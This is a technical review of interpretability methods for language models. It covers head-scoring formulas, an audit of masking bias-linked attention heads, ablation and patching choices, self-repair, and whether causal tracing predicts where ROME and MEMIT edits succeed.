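The most thorough check of a head-scoring formula so far concerns social bias, not facts. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They asked for a direct answer in one version and for step-by-step reasoning in the other, and used an automatic detector to label the responses fair or unfair. They then scored each head by

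$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \Big[ \big(W_O^h z_r^h\big) \cdot \bar v_{\text{ref}} \Big]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of response tokens, $W_O^h z_r^h$ is what head $h$ writes at token $r$, and $\bar v_{\text{ref}}$ is an average direction taken from the response. The plus sign sets negative values to zero. The formula uses the same rectified square that gave the top 5% of random heads 44% of the total, but it also averages over tokens.

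Han and colleagues standardised the scores within each layer, selected heads that scored highly on unfair responses, and masked them. For single questions with direct answers, the share of unfair responses fell from 57.9% to 28.5% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 31.7% to 10.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Random masking raised Llama's figure to 68.1%, which they took as a sign that untargeted masking can make bias worse.

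Alam rebuilt the procedure on the same two models with 60 questions and confirmed that direct answers were unfair much more often than reasoned ones. The map of head scores was reliable, since maps from separate halves of the data agreed closely. To find out what the map measured, Alam made another from the same scores, comparing long responses with short ones and ignoring the fairness labels. The correlation between the two maps across all heads was −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. Response length therefore seemed to explain the bias heads, because a model that picks a group tends to answer briefly and a model that declines tends to explain itself. Four further checks supported this explanation.

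Alam then overturned the explanation based on response length by asking Qwen the same questions with two more instructions, one for a detailed answer and one for a single short sentence, so that unfair responses could be long and fair ones short. The ten selected heads stayed the same. Across all responses, their score still correlated with length (−0.758). Among the short answers, which averaged ten tokens, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score, while the score had a correlation of 0.69 with the fairness label.

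The short answers varied little in length, which by itself makes a low correlation with length more likely. But the score still varied with the label, so it must reflect something besides length. With the other instructions, the correlation with length ranged from −0.68 to +0.22, so length may still contribute in some of these conditions.

The best single predictor of the score was which of the four instructions the prompt contained, which explained 64% of the variance, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. The instructions differed in wording, position and the format they asked for, so Alam could not tell which of these differences mattered. The experiment also could not show that the heads represent unfairness. Among the short answers, the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases, partly because a response had to contain a name to be labelled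 unfair.

### Random sets and a positive control

Alam also masked the selected heads and measured unfairness on 80 new questions. For comparison, Alam built ten random sets by replacing each selected head with another from the same layer, and discarded any set that made more than a fifth of the responses unclassifiable.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness rate, nothing masked | 0.762 | 0.708 |
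| Selected heads masked | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| Range over the usable random sets | 0.641 to 1.000 | 0.603 to 0.886 |

The selected heads fall well inside the random range. Compared with a single random set, they could have looked helpful, harmful or irrelevant depending on the set, so the original study's one random baseline is weak evidence of their effect. Das found the same problem with speakers, where five random sets with matching layers differed in accuracy by 0.642 on one model and by only 0.025 on another.

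Head selection also depended on how Alam interpreted $\bar v_{\text{ref}}$, which the original paper left partly undefined. Under one interpretation, removing the selected heads from Llama appeared to cut unfairness by 0.127, the only result in the direction the method predicts. But 31% of the responses had become unclassifiable, and Alam excluded the result, which would have looked like a success if those responses had been counted as fair.

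Finding no benefit might only mean that the test was too weak, so Alam added a positive control, a case where the procedure should find an effect. For this control, Alam masked heads that scored highly on fair responses but not on unfair ones. Eight responses in Qwen and thirteen in Llama changed from fair to unfair, and none changed from unfair to fair. Two other selections of heads gave similar results.

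This shows that the test can detect changes of that size, but it is weaker evidence that the score finds special heads. Under an earlier version of the labelling rule, three of Qwen's random sets also turned fair responses unfair without turning any unfair ones fair, and one did so 19 times. The control's unfairness rate fell outside the range of the random sets only in Llama.

The audit used compressed versions of both models and far fewer questions than the original study's 2,516, so it may have missed an effect that the full procedure would find. The audit is not evidence that maps of factual recall are wrong. A fact also has a definite answer token, which avoids the ambiguity of labelling a response unfair.

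A map can be reliable and still measure something other than its name suggests, and a strong correlation with an alternative explanation can also be misleading. Prompts about facts have a similar weakness. Questions about athletes' sports differ from questions about landmarks in wording, length and type of answer, so a head that responds to the template may look like a sports head. Wu and colleagues found that even simple changes to the sentence template could matter a great deal. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and the most important connections for choosing singular or plural verbs barely overlapped between the groups.

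### Skewed rankings can be real

A skewed ranking can still be accurate. If only one head copies the answer to the last position, as in Case A, an accurate score will give that head most of the credit. LOCOS's scores were also skewed, and ablation confirmed that its top heads mattered for retrieval. Das's hundred heads in Ultravox were less than a tenth of the model's heads, yet they could redirect its description almost every time.

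In both cases the evidence came from intervening on new examples, and very little of it came from the shape of the distribution. The interventions showed that the selected heads have a large effect, but not that they store anything.

### Controls for a head map

The simplest precaution is to publish the scores before any squaring, clipping or normalisation, along with the top heads' share of the total under a few reasonable formulas. If 5% of the heads hold 44% of the total after negative scores are set to zero and the rest are squared, readers also need to know whether those heads hold 15% or 40% of the total absolute score. Researchers should report effects as logit differences and, if they need a ratio, divide the summed effects by the summed gaps.

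A null distribution shows how concentrated the map would be if the heads had no special connection to the fact. It can be estimated by keeping the same prompts but scoring the heads for a wrong answer of the same type, such as Rome for the Eiffel Tower. Heads that raise the logits of cities in general will stay near the top. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomised weights, on networks with only some blocks reinitialised, and on partly trained versions of the model. In a study of facts, a difference from the fully randomised network is weak evidence, because that network stores no facts.

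The experimenter should select heads on one set of prompts and measure them on another that has new phrasings as well as new subjects. Repeating the selection on resampled prompts shows how much of the list is due to chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. For two lists of ten heads that share five, the index is 5/15, or one third.

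An ablation test needs many random sets of heads for comparison, each the same size as the selected set and drawn from the same layers. Alam recommends at least ten. Ten sets are enough to show how widely the effects vary, but even if ablating the selected heads has a larger effect than ablating any of them, the $p$-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random sets. Choosing random heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the selected heads would also help, since removing heads that write long vectors may damage the model regardless of what information those vectors carry. The results also depend on what replaces the ablated output.

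Every ablation should include a check that the model still produces normal text and a fixed rule for counting abnormal responses. For facts, the check should also cover the subject's other attributes and other subjects, as the tests for storage do.

As a positive control for factual recall, an experimenter could place a fact in known weights of a small network, as in Cases A and B. If the scoring method ranks the copying head in Case A above the MLP layer that stores the fact, its rankings cannot be used to determine where a larger model stores facts.

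## How ablation, patching and redundancy shift credit between components

A scoring formula starts from the change that an intervention produces, so a head's score depends on the choice of intervention as well as on any squaring or dividing that follows. In Case A, the small network worked out by hand, an MLP layer stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and a head copies it to the end of the prompt. Setting the head's output to zero lowers the Paris-minus-Rome logit difference from 2.7 to 0. Replacing it with the head's output on the Colosseum prompt lowers the difference to −2.7, so the head's score doubles from 2.7 to 5.4, even though the head has the same weights and does the same job in both experiments.

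### What replaces the missing output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the harm from losing the component's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can give later components false or contradictory information. In Case A, deletion accounts for 2.7 of the damage, and spoofing, through false evidence for Rome, accounts for another 2.7. Li and Janson argue that only deletion measures a component's importance.

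Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later layers that depend on it, even when the output carries no information. Suppose a head writes the same vector on every prompt and a later MLP layer depends on that vector. Zeroing the head could wreck the MLP layer's output, and the head would then get credit for every fact in the test set. Replacing the head's output with its average would change nothing. But if a head writes one of two very different vectors depending on the prompt, their average may be a vector that later layers never received in training.

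Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c = a)),\, f(x)\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. Li and Janson start with the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to lower this loss. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the minimum.

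They compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, scoring every attention head and MLP layer. The first column of figures below gives the median component's optimal-ablation effect as a share of its effect under each method. The second shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, which differ only in the names.

| Replacement value | Share of the effect left under optimal ablation | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
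|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For a typical component, about nine-tenths of the zero-ablation effect came from inserting a zero and one-tenth from the missing information. The correlation of 0.590 suggests that the scores did not all shrink by the same factor and that the ranking changed, so a study that uses zero ablation may pick different heads from one that uses matched prompts.

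Optimal ablation takes more work because every component needs its own trained vector. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes optimal ablation, trains each vector for up to 1,000 steps. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If nine in ten test prompts were about landmarks in Paris, the best constant for the head in Case A would represent something close to "Paris", and ablating the head would have almost no effect on those nine.

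Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They restored five attention layers at a time at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a high of 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. They trained the constant to make restoration work as well as possible, which partly explains the higher peak but not the lower scores elsewhere.

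A cleaner intervention therefore made this map more concentrated. But the peak is in late attention layers at the last token, where Geva and colleagues had found heads that extract attributes from the subject. The sharper map is better evidence of where the answer reaches the last token, but it adds little about which weights store the answer.

### Noise, swapped subjects and windows of layers

The choice of corruption also affects the evidence that MLP layers store facts. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts to compare adding noise to the subject with swapping in another subject. They restored blocks of neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. With blocks of five layers, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 under noise, as in Meng and colleagues' work, but the peak was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across block sizes, the peak was two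 to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that adding noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data, citing evidence from the name task. On normal sentences, the name mover heads put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Adding noise to the repeated name reduced this to 0.26, with 0.21 on the wrong name. Swapping the names kept the mechanism intact but reversed the names' roles. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer the name movers, the normalised logit difference recovered to 1.04 with swapped names but only to 0.49 with noise. The same heads could therefore look fully sufficient or half sufficient, depending on how the input was corrupted.

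The noise results may still be real, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim otherwise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping prompts gave a more concentrated map than adding noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping prompts where suitable pairs exist, because both prompts are then ordinary text.

Patching results also depend on which words the experimenter corrupts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", corrupting only the second "John" traces information about which name is repeated, and it missed most of the three name mover heads. Corrupting both names in the first clause traces the names themselves, and it found all three heads with almost every combination of metric and corruption method.

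Restoring several layers together raises the peak further. In the noise experiment, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of joint restoration with the sum of the single-layer effects. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring layers one at a time produced only a weak peak, near layer 15. Joint restoration may have a larger effect because it stops corrupted information from passing between neighbouring layers. The layers may also do something together that none can do alone, in which case the single-layer scores are too low. Under either explanation, the result applies to the whole block and does not show that the middle layer stores the fact.

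### Effects that gradients miss

Attribution patching replaces the intervention with a gradient estimate, so it can miss components with large effects. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared these estimates with full activation patching in Pythia-12B and found two causes of such misses.

The first is saturated attention. When an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, a gradient predicts almost no change in it. Among attention components, most of the misses that Kramár and colleagues found were queries and keys. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each patch and using the gradient only for the later steps. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

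Without this correction, a gradient map tends to understate the effect of routing, which depends on queries and keys. The correction applies only to a head's own queries and keys. If an earlier head changes where a later head attends, the gradient for the earlier head's output still passes through the later head's softmax, where the linear estimate can fail in the same way.

Direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises the answer's logit by 2.0 directly, while later layers respond by lowering it by 1.9. The total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 5%, the estimate becomes

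$$2.0 - 1.05 \times 1.9 = 0.005$$

which is twenty times too small. Kramár and colleagues' solution, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a ten-layer model where one later layer causes the whole reduction of 1.9, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2.0. After the small correction that GradDrop applies for the head's own layer, the average is about 0.23. That is more than twice the true effect, but high enough for the head to reappear in the ranking.

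Of three of the worst misses that GradDrop corrected, all in MLP layers, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if later layers cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist components and then run activation patching on each one. This removes false positives, but components whose effects were underestimated by the gradient may never be shortlisted, and so never tested individually. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large an effect could be missing from the shortlist.

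### Heads that erase earlier output

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head in a four-layer model for which this is false. For a head's output $b$ and the residual stream $a$ at some later point, they calculated

$$PR(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

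which is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if none of it remains. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1 and fell close to 0 in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of the earlier head's output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from what these heads read through their value matrices, a ratio of 0.91 remained after layer 2, compared with 0.12 normally. So the later heads were responding to the earlier one.

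Direct logit attribution scores what a head adds separately from what later heads remove. If a head adds 5 to the answer's logit and later heads remove 4.5 in response, the first head scores 5 and the later heads score −4.5 in total, although the logit rises by only 0.5. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by 0.5, because the later heads then have nothing to remove.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts that gave the head a misleading direct score. The model completes one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with "bottom", and direct logit attribution credited the early head with favouring "bottom" over "top". This credit stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose the word. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of other heads that direct logit attribution had ranked highly.

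A head like this could appear on a map of factual recall because its constant output happens to point towards the answer. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different answers and checking the result with activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so their work does not show how common the problem is.

### Two heads that back each other up

Self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, can also make a head's total effect smaller than its direct effect.

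Suppose Case A also has a second, later head that copies the city from "Tower", but only if the vector at "of" does not yet contain a city. The table gives the amount of $p$ that each head writes and the resulting logit difference.

| Heads ablated | First head writes | Second head writes | Paris minus Rome | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | |
| First | 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Second | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
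| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

Ablating either head alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the answer. Direct logit attribution gives the first head 2.7 and the second 0. Activation patching gives the same ranking. Copying the first head's clean output into the Colosseum run fully restores "Paris", while copying the second head's clean output, which is zero, restores nothing. The Shapley value, which averages the damage from removing a head over the two possible orders of removal, is 1.35 for each head.

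The MLP entry that stores the fact still scores 2.7 when ablated alone, so single ablations now identify the right component, but only by luck. Suppose instead that there is one head but two MLP layers that store the tower's location, and the later layer writes "Paris" only if the earlier one has not. Ablating either MLP layer alone scores 0, while ablating the head scores 2.7. The map would then credit only the head and omit both layers that store the fact.

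Trained models contain backups, including the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues coined "Hydra effect" for cases where a later attention layer compensates for an ablated one. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair on ordinary training text in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

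A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretability methods to choose which heads keep full attention in a more efficient model, and it describes a negligible patching effect as the sign of a dispensable component. But in the two-head example, each head is dispensable only while the other remains.

Ablating heads in growing groups can reveal some backups, because a head's contribution becomes visible once the head that covers for it is also removed. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used this as a cross-check in five models that had to copy a domain name or an IP address from the prompt. At each step they added the head whose removal did the most further damage, stopping when a step added less than 5% of the damage from the first head, or after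 ten heads. But they searched only the 30 heads with the largest effects when ablated alone, so two heads that fully covered for each other might never have entered the search.

### All 31 subsets of five heads

Researchers can test every combination of heads when the set is small. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) selected five heads for each of several tasks in Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters, then ablated all 31 non-empty subsets of each set. In some sets, ablating a single head caused most of the damage, while in others the damage depended on all five.

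The table compares the sum of the losses from ablating each of the five heads alone with the loss from ablating all five together. It covers arithmetic and questions about digits, such as whether a number is odd. Loss here means the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Model and task | Sum of five single ablations | All five ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 |
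| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 |
| Qwen, digits | 0.286 | 0.242 |
| Llama, digits | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, digits | 0.718 | 0.543 |

The joint loss is 5% to 24% smaller than the sum of the individual losses in every row. Heads that depend on one another would produce this pattern, since ablating one already removes part of what another contributes. Backups would make the joint loss larger than the sum. This does not show that backups are rare, because Quirke chose these heads for the damage caused by ablating each one alone, and ablating a head with a good backup does little damage.

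Quirke also ablated heads at every position and then restored them either within the prompt or at the answer. For the digit task in Llama, restoring the first head at the answer repaired all of its damage, and restoring it within the prompt repaired less than 1%. The third head showed the reverse pattern. An ablation score for the whole set combines these two contributions.

One head in Qwen had a large effect on questions about adding or subtracting clock times, and restoring it within the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head determines which operation the model performs, Quirke moved its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The rise was larger, at 1.338, in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head seems to have carried general information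 about the source prompt rather than a specific instruction to add.

These tests concern computation and use facts only as a control. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not rule out transferable states elsewhere. But the head in Qwen had passed ablation and restoration tests and would still have received the wrong label.

### When two methods agree on the top heads

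Different methods can still agree closely on which heads matter most. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attribution patching with full activation patching for the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B. The model had to continue abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where each letter stands for a word and the next item is B. Both methods estimated how much inserting a head's average output from clean prompts into a corrupted prompt would raise the probability of the correct answer.

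The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, was 0.60. The two top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads, while two random lists of 20 would usually share none. The overlap was 90% for the top-50 lists and 91% for the top-150 lists.

These numbers are compatible because a few heads with very large scores can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose 20 of the 5,120 heads have an effect of 1 under both methods, and the scores of all the others are independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The Pearson correlation would be about 0.975, even though the methods would agree only on the top 20. The Spearman correlation would be only about 0.01, because it gives every head equal weight. The observed 0.60 is much higher, but the two methods still differ a lot in how they order heads with small effects.

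Pinier and colleagues wanted to select the most important heads, and attribution patching was a good substitute for that purpose. The lower part of the ranking is much less reliable, so a study that compares the 1,000th head with the 2,000th should not depend on it. If many components each store a small part of a fact, their scores may all fall in this lower part, where the methods disagree.

The agreement also covers only one choice of method. Both measurements used the same prompts and replacement value, so the comparison tests the gradient approximation and not the intervention. Pinier and colleagues made the comparison in one model and do not assume that the agreement holds for the 16 others in their study. They also patched head outputs instead of queries and keys, the components that Kramár and colleagues found hardest to estimate.

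The model relied on the top heads, since ablating the 125 highest-ranked heads, about 2.4% of the total, lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing. But Pinier and colleagues drew the words for each pattern at random, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. The top 20 heads were almost the same under both methods, and none of them could have stored the answer.

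## Whether strong localisation predicts where an edit works

Experiments on MLP layers and attention heads have cast doubt on two inferences about model editing. The first is that if changing one layer makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that layer held "Paris". Editing looks like a more direct way to find where a fact is stored than ablation or patching, because it changes the weights themselves. Researchers make the reverse inference when they use localisation to choose which layer to edit.

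### Editing an MLP layer and editing attention

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found two sites where restoring clean activations helped recover the right answer. The early site was at the subject's last token, in the middle layers. Restoring the hidden state there at layer 15 raised the answer's probability by an average of 8.7 percentage points. MLP layers had larger effects at this site (up to 6.6 points) than attention layers (1.6). The late site was at the prompt's last token, in the last layers, where attention mattered more. They proposed that attention at the late site copies what the MLP layers at the early site recall, and tested this by editing the weights at each site.

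Their method for MLP layers, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the layer's second matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ stands for the subject. It is the layer's neuron activations at "Tower", averaged over 50 random openings to the text. The value $v_*$ comes from a search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer writes it at "Tower", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a". ROME then replaces $W$ with

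$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. A key that differs enough from $k_*$ gives nearly the same output as before, so the edit can move the Eiffel Tower and leave the Louvre in Paris. The search for $v_*$ starts from the answer the researcher wants and works backwards to a vector that produces it. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the layer used to write "Paris".

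Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should stay the same, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and token positions. It worked best at the subject's last token, and edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the early site. They took this agreement as confirmation that the MLP layers there store facts.

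"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested an edit at the late site by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, the centre of the late attention effect, limiting each weight's change to 0.001. After training on the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model repeated it on the original prompt. But when the prompt was "What is the Eiffel Tower?", its output described the tower as a symbol of France and then mentioned Paris. The output of the model edited with ROME described the tower as the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St Peter's Basilica.

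This is expected if layer 33 only carries facts to the output. However, the two edits differed in method as well as location. ROME averages over many contexts to find its key and value, while the attention edit was ordinary fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights could change. Meng and colleagues also used that kind of fine-tuning on MLP weights as a baseline. In GPT-2 XL, it succeeded on 99.1% of the edited statements but only 48.7% of paraphrases. The attention edit's failure on paraphrases may therefore come from the fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about what attention weights store.

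### Predicting edits one fact at a time

The agreement between tracing and ROME was between averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps predict where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method, MEMIT, usually edit in this model, yet both methods changed facts successfully.

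For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back when they restored clean MLP outputs in a window of five layers:

$$T = \frac{P_{\text{noised, restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}{P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{noised}}(o)}$$

The tracing effect $T$ runs from 0 to 1 in the same way as an activation patching score. If several token positions had an effect, they used the largest. They then edited the fact at that layer and calculated a rewrite score, which is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase:

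$$R = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o') - P_{\text{original}}(o')}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o')}$$

Here $o'$ is the new, false answer. If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between $T$ and $R$ across facts was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly worse edits. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing showed where to edit, it should be positive.

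Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the edits at all the tested layers. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%.

They then asked whether the mismatch came from comparing two different tasks. Causal tracing recovers a true answer from a noisy input, while ROME edits a model to give a false answer to a normal input. So they defined four more editing problems and repeated the analysis with ROME, MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. The table shows the most that tracing added to the prediction of edit success in each case.

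| Editing problem | Aim of the edit, for the Eiffel Tower | Most extra variance explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Rome" more likely | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make "Paris" less likely | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make "Paris" more likely | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | Make "Paris" more likely when noise hides the subject | 3.2% |

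Fact forcing matches the conditions of causal tracing most closely, and it is the only problem where tracing helped noticeably. Amplification has the same target answer but no noise, so Hase and colleagues attribute the difference to the noisy input. Even for fact forcing, choosing an early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than following the traces. Tracing added almost nothing for erasing a fact, although knowing the fact's location should help most there.

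These experiments traced and edited MLP layers, which other evidence links to factual storage. They test the general assumption that a component with a strong localisation score is a good place to change the behaviour. Because they did not trace or edit individual attention heads, they do not test whether head attribution can guide an edit.

### Whether there was anything left to predict

The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks because almost every edit succeeded, which left little variation in success for any measurement to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

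A short calculation shows how much of the result the last layer could account for. Suppose that eight layers have an average score of 0.98 and the last has an average of 0. The differences between layers then have a variance of about 0.095. Hase and colleagues report a typical prediction error of 0.073 once the layer is known, which adds a variance of about 0.005. The choice of layer would therefore explain

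$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.005} \approx 0.95$$

of the total, which is almost exactly what they found. So most of the explained variance probably reflects the fact that ROME fails at the last layer and works elsewhere. The correlation of −0.13 has a similar weakness, because nearly all the scores at layer 6 are close to 1.

Their other results considerably weaken this objection, because some methods and metrics leave more room for tracing to help. All rows below are for error injection in GPT-J.

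| Edit method and measure of success | $R^2$ from layer alone | $R^2$ with tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited statement | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, edited statement | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| MEMIT, edited statement | 0.677 | 0.678 |
| ROME, paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, paraphrases | 0.246 | 0.269 |

The choice of layer leaves about 32% of the variance in MEMIT's success unexplained, and tracing accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that. On paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance in ROME's success unexplained, and tracing accounts for 2.4 points. Some of the remaining variance on paraphrases may be noise that no predictor could explain, since each fact has only a few paraphrases.

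A higher $R^2$ can also reflect a negative relationship between tracing and edit success. When Hase and colleagues averaged success on edited statements, paraphrases and similar subjects, stronger tracing effects went with slightly lower success at most layers. The ceiling on ROME's scores explains why the first result looks so extreme, but there is no sign of a useful relationship where scores are further from that ceiling.

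If a fact is spread thinly over many layers, any edit will hit part of it, and the exact layer might not matter. To check this, they repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, the layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%. The layer again left little variance for tracing to explain, but tracing still added no more than 3.2% across all the editing problems and methods, so a concentrated signal was no better a guide to editing than a diffuse one.

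### Why averages can agree when single facts do not

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where a model's representations carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing finds where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from earlier and later layers. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If this is right, ROME's success at a layer shows that the layer could store the fact, but not whether it did before the edit.

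Causal tracing can still help choose where to edit. It drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Average tracing effects may also point to a useful range of layers. Suppose that tracing effects and edit success are both higher in the middle of a model than at the end. Their layer averages will then correlate strongly, even if knowing that tracing effects peak at layer 8 for one fact and layer 14 for another does not help choose where to edit either one.

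How closely average tracing effects match average edit success seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across layers in LLaDA and Dream, which both fill in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well beyond the layers that tracing identified. In both models, gradient-based attribution and the removal of MLP outputs closely agreed with causal tracing. In Dream, all three localisation methods therefore pointed to the same layers but were a poor guide to where edits work.

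Larger and newer models than GPT-J show a similar pattern. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used an improved version of ROME to edit facts one layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They found the best layer for each fact and the single layer that worked best on average for each dataset. On CounterFact, using that single layer for every fact gave success rates of 98.7% to 100%, compared with 100% when each fact had its own best layer, so there was very little to gain from locating individual facts.

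On a harder dataset of biographical passages, the gaps were wider. In Gemma3-12B, the success rate was 93.0% with the best layer for each passage, 85.4% with the best fixed layer and 68.2% with the layer chosen by causal tracing. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 89.0%, 82.6% and 68.9%. But Datta and colleagues found that tracing did better than choosing layers at random, so its averages were of some use for choosing a layer.

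Their own method for choosing a layer, which beat tracing in most comparisons, uses gradients for both the old answer and the new one:

$$\text{score}(L) = \sum_i \nabla_{L}\,\ell(\text{old}_i) \cdot \nabla_{L}\,\ell(\text{new}_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on a question with the given answer, and $\nabla_L$ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer $L$. A high score means that the weight changes affecting the two answers overlap at that layer. Because the score depends on the replacement answer as well as the original, it measures how suitable a layer is for a particular kind of edit. It would be a poor measure of where the model stored the original fact, since that location cannot depend on a replacement chosen later.

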